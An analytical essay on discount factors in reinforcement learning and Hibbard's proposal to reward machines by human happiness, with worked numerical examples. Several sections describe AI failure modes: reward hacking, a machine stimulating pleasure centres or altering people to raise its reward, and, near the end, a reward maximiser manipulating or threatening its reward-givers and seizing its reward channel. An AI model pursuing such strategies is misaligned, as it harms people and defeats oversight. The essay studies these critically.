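# Long-term weighting of reward in powerful learning agents: discount rates and the pursuit of immediate pleasure

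## What a discount factor does to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical score. After each action, the agent receives part of that score as a number called the reward, and it often has to choose between a reward now and rewards later. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

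The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued from this, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), that powerful machines rewarded for human happiness must weight the long term heavily, or else they will give people immediate pleasure at the cost of lasting unhappiness. That claim needs testing. Even if long-term weighting is necessary, it may not be enough, and the mathematics already gives some reason to doubt that it is.

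### States, actions and the return

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard scheme. At every time step the agent is in a state, a description of the situation so complete that nothing earlier in the history would improve the choice. The agent picks an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. A policy is the rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each possible action. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a weight:

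G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward one step after that, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Because outcomes usually depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return across possible futures.

With γ = 0, every term except r₀ vanishes, so the agent is myopic and values only the immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, late rewards count almost as much as early ones. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) illustrates the difference with two algorithms. The myopic one may settle for early rewards and miss larger later ones, while the one with γ near 1 may give up early rewards to get larger later ones.

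Myopia does no damage when an action affects only its own reward and not the next state, because picking the best immediate reward each time then also gives the best return, whatever γ is. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes such problems as repeated one-period optimisation and contrasts them with long-horizon credit assignment, which means finding out which earlier actions caused a later reward. So γ matters only when an action changes the next state, which is surely the normal case when the action is done to a person.

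The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, is a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead still matter to the agent.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps ahead | Weight of a reward 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Rewards beyond the horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the hundredth step, and a reward of 200 that arrives 500 steps from now outweighs a reward of 1 now. Because the horizon is measured in steps, γ is a poor guide to foresight in the everyday sense unless the length of a step is also given. At γ = 0.999, the horizon is about 17 minutes for an agent that acts once a second and nearly three years for one that acts once a day.

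### A pleasure that costs more than it gives

Suppose an agent can give someone a pleasure that brings a reward of +1 at once and −0.1 at every later step, without end. Abstaining brings 0 throughout. The return from the pleasure is

1 − 0.1(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 1 − 0.1γ/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9, the fraction γ/(1−γ) equals 9, the return is +0.1, and the agent takes the pleasure. At γ = 0.95, the fraction equals 19, the return is −0.9, and the agent refuses it. The agent's choice changes at γ = 10/11, about 0.909. Both agents have the same facts, and each correctly picks the action with the higher return under its own γ. Without discounting, the total harm would cancel the pleasure after ten steps and keep growing.

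The threshold for refusing the pleasure rises as the harm gets smaller. For a loss of h per step, it is γ = 1/(1+h), which is about 0.990 for a loss of 0.01 and about 0.999 for a loss of 0.001. Delaying the harm also raises the threshold. If the loss of 0.1 per step begins only at step 30, the agent with γ = 0.95, which refused the pleasure before, now takes it for a return of about +0.57. No γ below 1 is therefore high enough to make the agent refuse in every case, and a designer who wants it to refuse needs a rough idea of how small and how delayed the harm will be.

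The opposite case is a loss now for a gain later, as in Rawat's running example of a bus engine. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 per period, with an even chance that it moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 per period, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and restores low mileage. A myopic manager with a high-mileage engine compares 0.2 with −0.5 and never replaces it. At γ = 0.9, replacement is the better choice. Starting with a high-mileage engine, the best policy is worth 4.31, while keeping that engine forever is worth 2. Solving the same equations for the point where the two choices are equally good gives a γ of about 0.61.

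Economists usually speak of a discount rate r, which measures how fast the weight of later rewards falls, with γ = 1/(1+r). A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent per step and a γ of 0.99 to about 1 per cent, so a low rate means a long view. (The agent takes the harmful pleasure whenever its discount rate exceeds 10 per cent, which is the harm per step as a share of the pleasure.) But some authors in reinforcement learning call γ itself the "discount rate", so that a "low discount rate" describes a very short-sighted agent, the reverse of the economists' meaning. Zhao mentions this usage, whereas Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls γ the discount factor. Hibbard's later essay *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* attributes different "temporal discount rates" to different mental processes, with the limbic system responding to immediate threats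 and rewards and the prefrontal cortex considering long-term consequences. It is safer to call γ the discount factor and to keep "low discount rate" for a γ close to 1.

### Why designers discount at all

The simplest reason to choose a γ below 1 is to keep the return finite in tasks that never end. An agent that earns 1 per step forever has a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 its return is infinite, but so is that of an agent that earns 2 per step, so the return no longer ranks one above the other. Tasks that end, such as a game of chess, don't have this problem, and γ = 1 is a legitimate choice for them.

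The discount factor γ also affects how quickly and reliably an agent learns. Many methods bootstrap, which means that they estimate the value of a state as the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. When the agent has an exact model of its environment, each full pass of these updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This guarantees that the error falls to a tenth of its original size within about 22 passes at γ = 0.9, about 230 at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999. The guarantee does not hold with neural networks. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the risks of unstable learning and inflated value estimates are greater in practice when γ is close to 1, because the updates then pass errors on more strongly.

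*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) used a deep learning agent to control a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution, on a standard test problem. With a suitably adjusted reward, the agent learned best at the default discount factor, γ = 0.99. Larger values made long-term planning easier but learning less stable, and the resulting policies tended to solve the problem more slowly. One way around this is to start with a lower γ and raise it during training. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that this can improve learning, and compared it with children, whose ability to wait for a preferred reward develops markedly only at about three or four years of age.

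Uncertainty about the future is another reason to discount. Manning's *concept discount factor in category reinforcement learning*, an extract from the textbook *Grokking Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that randomness accumulates the further ahead one looks, which makes estimates of the return vary more, and that discounting reduces this variance. If a process survives each step with probability γ, the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum, and the expected number of rewards is 1/(1−γ). A γ of 0.99 then represents a belief that the process has a one per cent chance of ending at each step, not indifference to the future.

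The same randomness makes credit assignment hard. If a pleasure at step 0 lowers the reward at step 500, any of the roughly five hundred actions in between might seem to have caused the drop. A γ close to 1 makes the late loss count but doesn't identify its cause. An agent may therefore give the future enough weight for the example and still keep giving the pleasure, because it has never connected the pleasure to the loss. Hibbard addresses this problem in his 2004 paper, where he describes the brain as learning a simulation model to trace cause and effect between behaviours and outcomes.

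The last ordinary reason for discounting is that people may prefer sooner to later. Rawat explains that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about a person's preferences. Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from two conditions, roughly that preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates, and that people prefer an earlier reward to an otherwise equal later one. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) cites a comprehensive 2002 review which concluded that, as a description of human behaviour, the model "has little empirical support". Pitis replies that people regularly violate rationality, so the finding does not rule out discounting as a rule for how one should choose.

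### Part of the goal, or a setting for training

Of these reasons for discounting, impatience and a real chance that the process will stop concern the goal itself, while stable learning concerns how the agent is trained.

Zhao's example of the first kind is an agent that receives +1 on reaching a destination. Without discounting, it has no incentive to hurry, since the reward is the same whenever it arrives. With discounting, each wasted step lowers the return, so the agent learns to go straight there. Changing γ in this task changes what the designer is asking for. Ideally, Zhao writes, the discount factor should come from the task in this way, but with deep neural networks a lower γ generally gives much more stable performance, even when the real objective has no discounting. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* acknowledges that people often choose γ by trial and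 error.

Some researchers distinguish between two discount factors to prevent confusion. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a separate symbol to the evaluation discount factor, which defines the value to estimate. The other is the regularizer in the title, a deliberate restraint that stops a learner from fitting the noise in limited data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar tradeoff, in which a shortened horizon introduces bias because the agent pursues a modified objective, while a long one raises the risk of overfitting.

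In the harmful-pleasure example, this bias alone determines whether the agent refuses or accepts. A designer who cares about the undiscounted sum might lower γ from 0.95 to 0.9 because training is unstable. The training curve improves, but the finished agent now provides the harmful pleasure, even though nobody decided that later suffering matters less. Hibbard's warning therefore has some practical importance, because engineers often have ordinary reasons to lower γ.

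One fixed discount factor also probably cannot express what people care about. Pitis imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, worth 100 (low), 0 (middle) and 50 (high). The agent can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns values to four routes that combine these paths. These preferences do not look irrational, but no model with one state per path and a fixed γ below 1 can reproduce them. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the mixed routes give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis derives a more flexible weight on future reward from seven axioms of rational choice. This weight may vary with the state and the action, and may even exceed 1 for a time, as long as discounting prevails in the long run.

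### How far, when, and of what

The example of the harmful pleasure assumed that the agent's reward drops at the moment a person suffers the later harm. This rarely happens in real systems, so γ, which sets how far ahead the agent looks, is only one of the things a designer has to get right.

The timing of the measurement also matters. A designer might ask people how their lives are going a year after the agent acted, and give the reward then. An agent that acts daily with γ = 0.9 would give that reward almost no weight, so late measurement requires a long horizon. But a designer who can predict the harm can also subtract it from the reward in advance. If the pleasure is worth 1 and the harm totals 2, the immediate reward becomes −1, and even a myopic agent refuses. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) turns a similar idea into a design principle. It treats the environment's own γ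 as given and evaluates each candidate reward function by how far a second, "subjective" discount factor could fall before the reward stopped favouring the desired behaviour. Agents reliably learned fast from rewards that tolerated a low value. The reward can therefore account for long-term consequences even when the agent barely looks ahead, provided that someone or something has foreseen them.

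The discount factor does not change what the reward measures. If the sensor registers smiles, and the person goes on smiling while their life gets worse, the −0.1 never appears in the sum and no choice of γ will produce a refusal. A longer horizon can even make the problem worse. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) studies agents that trace nerve fibres through brain images. It cites an earlier finding by Théberge and colleagues that such agents may loop around in the white matter instead of finishing at the grey matter, since every extra step collects more reward. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the 2023 experiments, a search over settings mostly selected a γ between 0.5 and 0.85, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. The paper suggests that the temporary loss of reward on entering a loop may be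 enough to deter a greedier agent. This explanation for the low values is a conjecture, and Théberge and colleagues had reported better results at higher γ, though they tried nothing below 0.85.

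## A machine rewarded by human happiness: Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard's proposal began as an alternative to giving robots laws. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined three in 1942, the first forbidding a robot to injure a human being. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) objected that laws are always ambiguous, and worried about a super-intelligent machine searching them for loopholes like a lawyer. He wanted to build concern for people into the reward from which the machine learns. Long-term weighting of that reward became part of the design later.

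### How the long term entered the design

Hibbard's 2001 design has two stages. First, fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers then build what those machines have learned into much more powerful machines as a fixed source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.

The column gives no rule for weighing a pleasure now against misery later. It does suggest that the machines learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors' programs predict securities prices, and use the predictions as rewards too. With good forecasts, even a short-sighted machine could then take later harm into account. But Hibbard did not say how much predicted happiness should count relative to the happiness the machine observes now. If present happiness counts for more, the machine could still favor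 an immediate pleasure that leads to later misery.

Hibbard discussed the delay between an action and its result in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, a conference paper from about 2002. Animal brains have a mechanism that links a behaviour to its reward when the delay is short and predictable. Hibbard suggested that consciousness extends this mechanism, because a brain can remember or imagine a behaviour and its distant result in quick succession, which lets the mechanism connect them. A machine with a good enough simulator could similarly connect something it did for a person to that person's unhappiness years later. Hibbard expected such machines to "balance immediate gratification with the best long-term happiness of humans", much as people do for themselves, which is a low standard because people often get the balance wrong.

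Hibbard's book from the same period, *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), has twenty chapters, none with a title about time or discounting. The best guide to its view is Hibbard's own description in *Re: FAI and SSSM* (2002), a message to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hibbard wrote there that the book depicts a kind of heaven on earth, on the assumption that machines learn from human happiness and solve the credit assignment problem "so they can reason about long term happiness". This describes an ability to reason about the long term, which is separate from how much weight the machine should give it.

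The 2004 paper, written for a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, filled that gap by calling for heavy long-term weighting. Hibbard argued that this was needed to avoid "degenerate behaviors for immediate human pleasure at the cost of long term unhappiness", but he did not say how heavy the weighting should be. If the machine acts once a day and should care about a person's next three decades or so, γ has to be about 0.9999. If it acts once a second, γ has to be about 0.999999999, far above the values engineers ordinarily use.

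A year later, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard also changed what the reward measures, from people's immediate pleasure to their expressions of long-term life satisfaction. He preferred this to a complicated formula for well-being because it lets each person judge their own life, which he thought respected human freedom best.

The two changes are easy to confuse, since both have "long-term" in their names. The new measure would give some protection against the pursuit of immediate pleasure even without the other change. Satisfaction with one's life as a whole presumably changes slowly, so a single dose of pleasure would raise the reward only a little, even for a machine that looks just a few steps ahead. That slow change also makes a long horizon more necessary, because the rewards for doing a person lasting good would arrive late.

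### The argument and its assumptions

Hibbard argued for long-term weighting in only two sentences, so this account fills in some of the steps. A machine much more intelligent than people could find quick and easy ways to please them. The 2005 essay gives one example, perfect virtual-reality entertainment that people might become addicted to, in a list of issues that will compete for public attention. The danger is small with a weak machine and grows with the machine's ability to produce whatever its sensors register as happiness.

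A learner with a short horizon will then choose the immediate pleasure, as the agent with γ = 0.9 did in the earlier example of a harmful pleasure. This assumes that the pleasure comes before the harm, and that no option that is better for people is also more pleasant at once. If good treatment also pleases people immediately, even a myopic machine will choose it. The problem arises when what is good for people is not immediately pleasant, as with exercise or a difficult course of study.

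With heavy long-term weighting, the later unhappiness outweighs the pleasure and the machine refuses. For that to happen, the unhappiness has to register as low reward when it comes. This assumption carries the most weight, and it fails, as with the smile sensor earlier, if someone loses their friends and interests to a pleasure and goes on reporting that life is fine. (In 2006 a correspondent put an extreme version to Hibbard, in which the machine leaves everyone's pleasure centres permanently switched on.)

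Hibbard expected heavy long-term weighting to cause machines to use their simulation models to analyse what makes people happy over the long term. A machine that looks decades ahead has a strong incentive to learn which conditions make a life go well, because knowledge about things like careers and marriages can greatly raise its return, while a machine that looks only a few minutes ahead has no use for it.

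A machine with an incentive to predict the distant future still has to learn how to do it. In Hibbard's design, separate learning processes build the simulation model and are rewarded for accurately predicting the machine's sensory input. Processes that predict the near future supply useful input to those that predict further ahead. This arrangement is sensible, but it provides far more feedback on short-term predictions than on long-term ones. A machine can test predictions about the next second many thousands of times a day, but it has to wait thirty years to test a single prediction about a person's next thirty years.

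The decision is also sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the machine's model predicts a loss of 0.05 per step instead of the true 0.1. At γ = 0.95 the machine calculates a return of +0.05 and provides the pleasure, although the true return is −0.9. Raising γ to 0.99 would correct this mistake, but it would also make the machine's choices depend more on its predictions about the distant future, which are usually the least reliable.

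Hibbard gave reasons to worry about those predictions. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* he observed that instability limits the prediction of complex systems, however powerful the computer, and that minds are especially unpredictable and will become more so as intelligence rises. He was explaining why people can say little about a world with super-intelligent machines, but the machines would face the same difficulty, because they would have to predict the happiness of people living in that world. He also claimed in the essay that a machine that knew everyone in the world well could predict economics and politics. This may be right for large groups over short periods, but the argument depends on forecasting how particular people will feel about their lives many years after the machine has changed the conditions in which they live.

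### People as an example of the problem

Hibbard supported the design with an analogy to human unhappiness that he took from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. His source for the "paradox of hedonism" is Frankl's 1969 book *The Will to Meaning*. As Hibbard states it, people find happiness when their lives have a meaning or purpose outside their own pleasure, not when they strive for immediate pleasure.

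*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* restates this in terms of reinforcement learning. On this account, people fail to find happiness because they weight short-term rewards too strongly against long-term ones, and because their simulation models of what will make them happy are inaccurate. In Hibbard's picture of the brain, too much influence from the quick limbic processes relative to the far-sighted prefrontal ones would amount to discounting too steeply. He requires the machine to have a low discount rate, which addresses the first fault, and a good model of what causes life satisfaction, which addresses the second.

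The translation loses part of Frankl's point. A person can plan for a lifetime of pleasure, saving money and avoiding hangovers, and still be seeking pleasure. On Frankl's view as Hibbard reports it, such a person should also miss happiness, because what matters is having a purpose beyond one's own pleasure. A lower discount rate would not help them. Hibbard could reply that an accurate model would, since it would show that pleasure-seeking doesn't work. That seems fair, but the solution then depends, again, on the model rather than the weighting.

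A machine could escape the paradox in one respect, because the happiness it pursues is somebody else's. It might make people happy by helping them pursue their own purposes, but it might also take those purposes away. Hibbard expected intelligent machines eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and he listed the degeneration of "a dependent and idle population" among the threats. If happiness depends on purpose, a machine with a long horizon would sometimes have to refrain from doing work it could easily do.

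Psychologists distinguish hedonic accounts of well-being, which identify it with pleasure and the absence of pain, from eudaimonic accounts, which identify it with living a meaningful life and realising one's abilities. Hibbard cited a 2001 review of research on both by Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, and remarked that, for all their disagreement, psychologists "are all looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction". That remark overstates their agreement. Researchers in the hedonic tradition commonly use life satisfaction as one of their measures, alongside good and bad moods, but someone who holds a eudaimonic view can reasonably say that a person might be satisfied for decades with a life that wastes their abilities. Choosing life satisfaction as the target therefore takes a side in the dispute, or at least a position that one side would not accept, whatever the value of γ.

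A person who discounts steeply suffers the later consequences of their own decisions, whereas in Hibbard's design the machine decides and the person lives with the result. A far-sighted machine that serves a short-sighted person will sometimes have to withhold what the person asks for, because they will be more satisfied in ten years without it. In the conference paper, Hibbard had compared his design to democracy, which trusts people to judge their own best interests. Under heavy long-term weighting, the machine still relies on people's judgement, but their later judgements about their lives usually outweigh their present wishes.

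### What addiction does and doesn't confirm

Addiction looks like the closest human parallel to the behaviour Hibbard wanted to prevent, since people with addictions accept lasting harm for an immediate reward. If his diagnosis is right, they should discount the future more steeply than others, and making a learner discount more steeply should make it seek drugs more. Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the evidence on the first prediction and present a computer simulation of the second.

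Palod and colleagues describe fairly consistent evidence from numerous studies that people with substance use disorders overvalue immediate drug rewards and undervalue natural rewards that come later. Warren Bickel and colleagues proposed in 2014 that how steeply a person discounts future rewards could serve as a marker of how severe their addiction is and predict who is susceptible to addiction.

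A difference in discounting between drug users and non-users is only a correlation. Steep discounting may lead people to take drugs, long drug use may make people discount more steeply, or something else, such as a chaotic childhood, may contribute to both. A study that measured discounting before anyone in the group had used drugs could rule out the second explanation but not the third, so steep discounting could predict addiction well without being one of its causes.

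Computer models can show causes, but only inside the model. David Redish's influential 2004 model treated addiction as a fault in learning. It rests on the prediction error, which is the reward an agent gets plus the reward it now expects, minus the reward it had expected before. When food turns out better than expected, the error is positive and the agent raises its estimate of the food's value. Once the estimate is right, the error is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine carries this signal in the brain. Drugs act on dopamine directly, so Redish added a term to the error that learning cannot cancel. As a result, the agent finds the drug better than expected every time, and its estimate of the drug's value keeps rising.

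Discounting does not cause that fault, and making the agent more patient would not fix it. An agent with γ close to 1 counts a later punishment almost in full, but the punishment has a fixed size, so a value that grows with every dose will eventually exceed it.

Palod and colleagues extended a different model of this kind, in which decisions form a hierarchy. An upper level might choose "get coffee", and lower levels break this down into walking to the café and then into single movements. Each level learns its values from the level above, and the drug adds a fixed bias to the error at every level. In this model the values do settle, but the drug's value is higher at each level than at the one above by the amount of the bias. The drug can therefore have a low value at the upper, more cognitive level and a high value at the habitual level. This fits experiments in which people with addictions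 respond strongly to a drug that they themselves value fairly little.

Earlier versions had left out discounting, and adding it was awkward because one step at an upper level covers several steps below. With a single discount factor for all levels, even food lost value towards the bottom of the hierarchy. Palod and colleagues gave the lower levels factors closer to 1 to match their shorter steps. With two steps at each level for every step at the level above and γ = 0.9 at the top, the factors from top to bottom are 0.9, about 0.95 and about 0.97. A food reward of 10 then had the same value at all three levels, 9 when it came soon and 8.1 when it came later.

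They then let the agent choose between food worth 15 and a drug worth 15 that brought an unavoidable punishment of −10, with a drug bias of 3. Steeper discounting increased drug-seeking at every level of the hierarchy. This supports the link that Hibbard assumed, but in a simplified version of the task, steep discounting does not produce drug-seeking by itself. If both rewards come at once and the punishment follows one step later, the drug is worth 15 − 10γ and the food 15, so without the bias an agent with any γ above 0 prefers the food. If the bias raises the drug's value by 3, the agent prefers the drug whenever γ is below 0.3, and if it raises the value by 6, whenever γ is below 0.6. Steep discounting therefore makes a faulty learning signal more harmful in this version of the task.

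Hibbard pictures a short-sighted limbic system at odds with a far-sighted prefrontal cortex, but the model produces a similar conflict without that division. All its levels share one effective discount rate, and the agent's better judgement still conflicts with its habits because the drug has distorted the learning signal. Which account is closer to the truth about people remains open, and a simulation can't settle it, since the modellers chose both the discount factor and the drug's effect.

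Hibbard's two human faults, short-sightedness and a poor model of one's own happiness, therefore seem insufficient to explain addiction. Palod and colleagues observe that people with long-term disorders often struggle to resist a drug even though they strongly want to quit and are fully aware of the harm. If the learning-fault models are right, the problem lies in the signal from which these people learn what to value. The corresponding fault in Hibbard's machine would lie in its reward, and neither a long horizon nor an accurate model of the world would correct it.

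### The clauses that time weighting cannot replace

Hibbard did not expect long-term weighting to solve every problem, and the rest of his design addresses others. One is how to combine the happiness of many people. In 2001 he warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. But a learning agent still needs a single number, and in the later texts he tries to make that number safe.

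Suppose happiness runs from −10 to +10, and two people are at +5 and −5, for an average of 0. If the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 5. A machine rewarded by average happiness therefore has an incentive to kill, and a longer horizon strengthens it because the machine receives the higher average at every later step. In 2004 Hibbard proposed continuing to count people after their deaths, at the maximally unhappy value. The death then lowers the average to −2.5, so the machine has no motive to kill.

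But this remedy rates any life above −10 as better than death, so the machine would have to prolong the life of a patient in terrible pain who wants to die. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* acknowledges that euthanasia is politically contested and leaves the question to a political process.

Another clause gives unhappiness much more weight than happiness, so that the machine concentrates on people who are badly off. Hibbard compared this to a mother who attends most to the children who need it most. In 2005 he went further and adopted a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which the machine should maximise the happiness of the least happy people. He saw that one inconsolable person could then absorb all the machine's efforts, but hoped that a super-intelligence would be able to relieve any unhappiness. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that the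 method of combining people's happiness should give the machine no reason simply to increase or reduce the number of people. None of these decisions about whose happiness counts, and how much, can be made by choosing a discount factor, which only sets the weight of one time relative to another.

Recognition is a further problem. Hibbard's 2001 machine had a fixed ability to recognise happy people. By 2004 he thought this unsafe because machines would change the world. He proposed two sets of learning processes instead. One keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded by the happiness that the first detects. Critics had objected that a machine with such rewards would manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied in 2005 that this assumes people can recognise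 humans better than a super-intelligent machine can, an assumption he called absurd. If the machine did count the dolls as happy humans, heavy long-term weighting would favour making durable ones.

Long-term weighting also creates a problem that other clauses of the proposal must address. The further ahead the machine looks, the more it gains from a better simulation model, and a better model may require computers and energy that people need. The 2005 essay therefore allows the machine to expand its computing resources only when it predicts that the gain in accuracy will produce a net increase in human happiness. The machine has to make that prediction with its existing model, so this limit on the model's growth depends on how accurate the model already is.

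Hibbard's last worry was about who sets the reward. Without political control, he wrote, powerful machines would take on the values of the organisations that built them, which are profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. A high γ would make such a machine give more weight to future profit or power. It would look after people's long-term happiness only as far as doing so served those ends.

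## Pleasure that never stops: the objection from permanent stimulation

Heavy long-term weighting gives Hibbard's machine a reason to withhold a pleasure only if unhappiness follows it. A drug or an electrode that kept a person in ecstasy for life would earn the machine a high reward at every step. Critics raised this objection in 2003 and again in 2006. Hibbard rejected it both times, but in 2012 he withdrew the proposal for a closely related reason.

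### Euphoride and pleasure centres

In May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on the SL4 mailing list that a machine built to Hibbard's 2001 design could earn its reward with "euphoride", by which he presumably meant a drug that produces only euphoria.

Hibbard replied the next day that a machine that only reacted to stimuli to satisfy immediate values would have nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine would build a model of the world that links happiness to a loving family, enough food, exercise, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness to causes such as loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, who starts out with simple values such as warmth and milk and comes to value its mother in a much richer way. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice is a simple value for him, but his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or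 replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This reply works against ordinary drugs, because addiction tends to end in misery and a far-sighted machine with a good model would foresee that, but it doesn't work against euphoride. Family and work are on Hibbard's list because they make people happy in their present lives. A machine that pursues happiness needs those causes only until it finds a stronger one, and with an accurate model it would identify euphoride as stronger. The example of his wife has a similar gap. Hibbard presumably refuses to drug her because he cares about her and not only about the sound of her voice, whereas the machine gets its reward from the sound.

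In 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, sharpened the objection. Hibbard had challenged his critics to find a failure that would occur even under six generous conditions, including that the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any person does and knows what produces long-term happiness in each individual. Powell answered that such a machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard pointed to his 2005 standard of long-term life satisfaction. Powell replied that permanent stimulation is long-term life satisfaction, and that if it were not, the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

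Hibbard answered that most people would not recognise someone in that condition as satisfied with life. They look for someone who is physically and socially active, has love and meaningful work, and enjoys intelligent conversation, and the machine would learn to look for the same things. This is a much better reply than the one from 2003, but it does not depend on how the machine weights future reward. If a stimulated person scores badly by this standard, they do so from the first minute, so even a myopic machine would refuse to stimulate them.

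Powell then said that he cares about what people say they want, whereas the machine would consider only what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that the machine would take into account what people say, because speech is an important part of how they express their emotions. But it would also count what they say afterwards. If someone objects today and then gives thanks every day for thirty years, a machine with a long horizon weighs one objection against nearly eleven thousand thanks. The machine also keeps relearning from people what satisfaction looks like, so it could change its standard for satisfaction by changing the people.

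A better-known dispute from the same year concerned smiley faces. Yudkowsky had asked in a draft book chapter whether a machine with Hibbard's 2001 values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered much as he had about the smiling dolls, that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky replied in the essay *Magical Categories* that telling the two apart is easy but doesn't settle whether both count as smiles, because photographs of smiles and frowns fit a category that includes molecular smileys as well as one that excludes them. Yudkowsky seems to have the better argument, but it concerns what the machine recognises as happiness, not when the happiness comes, so it applies equally at every γ.

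### When a longer horizon makes the failure worse

Suppose permanent stimulation earns the machine a reward of 1 per step forever, while a good life earns 0.8 because it includes bad days. With discount factor γ, a constant reward of c per step gives a return of c/(1−γ), so the return from stimulation is 25% higher. Changing γ scales both returns by the same factor, so it cannot reverse their order.

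Long-term weighting does rule out stimulation that ends badly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, recall the 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre became addicted to pressing a button and even forgot to eat and sleep. Suppose the stimulation earns a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, after which the subject dies and earns nothing. Its return is (1−γ¹⁰)/(1−γ), which falls below that of the good life once γ exceeds about 0.85. A far-sighted machine would therefore not let its subject starve, but its best option would be to feed the subject and continue the stimulation.

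The other example grants Hibbard's reply to Powell. The reward is now satisfaction as people themselves recognise it, so a stimulated person scores badly. The machine can, however, alter people so that they are content with less. Suppose that this costs 20 now, through distress and resistance, and gains 0.2 at every later step. Compared with leaving people alone, the return is

−20 + 0.2(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = −20 + 0.2γ/(1−γ)

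This is positive only when γ exceeds 100/101, or about 0.990.

| γ | Return from permanent stimulation | Return from a good life | Gain or loss from altering people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | −18.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 80 | −0.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 800 | +179.8 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 8,000 | +1,979.8 |

A machine that heavily discounts future reward leaves people as they are because altering them takes too much effort. With a discount factor of 0.9999, roughly what Hibbard's machine would need if it acted once a day, that effort is trivial compared with the future reward.

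Altering people, like a difficult course of study, brings a loss now and a lasting gain, so a discount factor that favours one tends to favour the other. This also conflicts with Hibbard's reason for wanting long-term weighting. In the earlier example of a harmful pleasure, a harm of 0.01 per step required a γ above about 0.990, the same point at which altering people becomes worthwhile for the machine. If the harm is 0.1 per step, any γ between about 0.909 and 0.990 avoids both failures. That range disappears if the initial loss from altering people drops from 20 to 2, as it might when the machine gets better at it. The numbers are invented, but whenever the loss comes first and the gain lasts, a higher γ makes alteration more attractive.

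### The general argument about reward

The same difficulty arises for any capable agent whose goal is to receive a signal. Much of the theory concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). It combines a general method of prediction with the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it shows what a very capable reward maximiser would do. In a 2005 book on the same theory, Hutter observed that a sufficiently intelligent agent could increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who hand it out. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) lists whether AIXI would do this among several questions about such agents, most of them still open. According to the short article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued before the 2011 papers on the subject that AIXI would find ways to control the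 channel through which its reward arrives.

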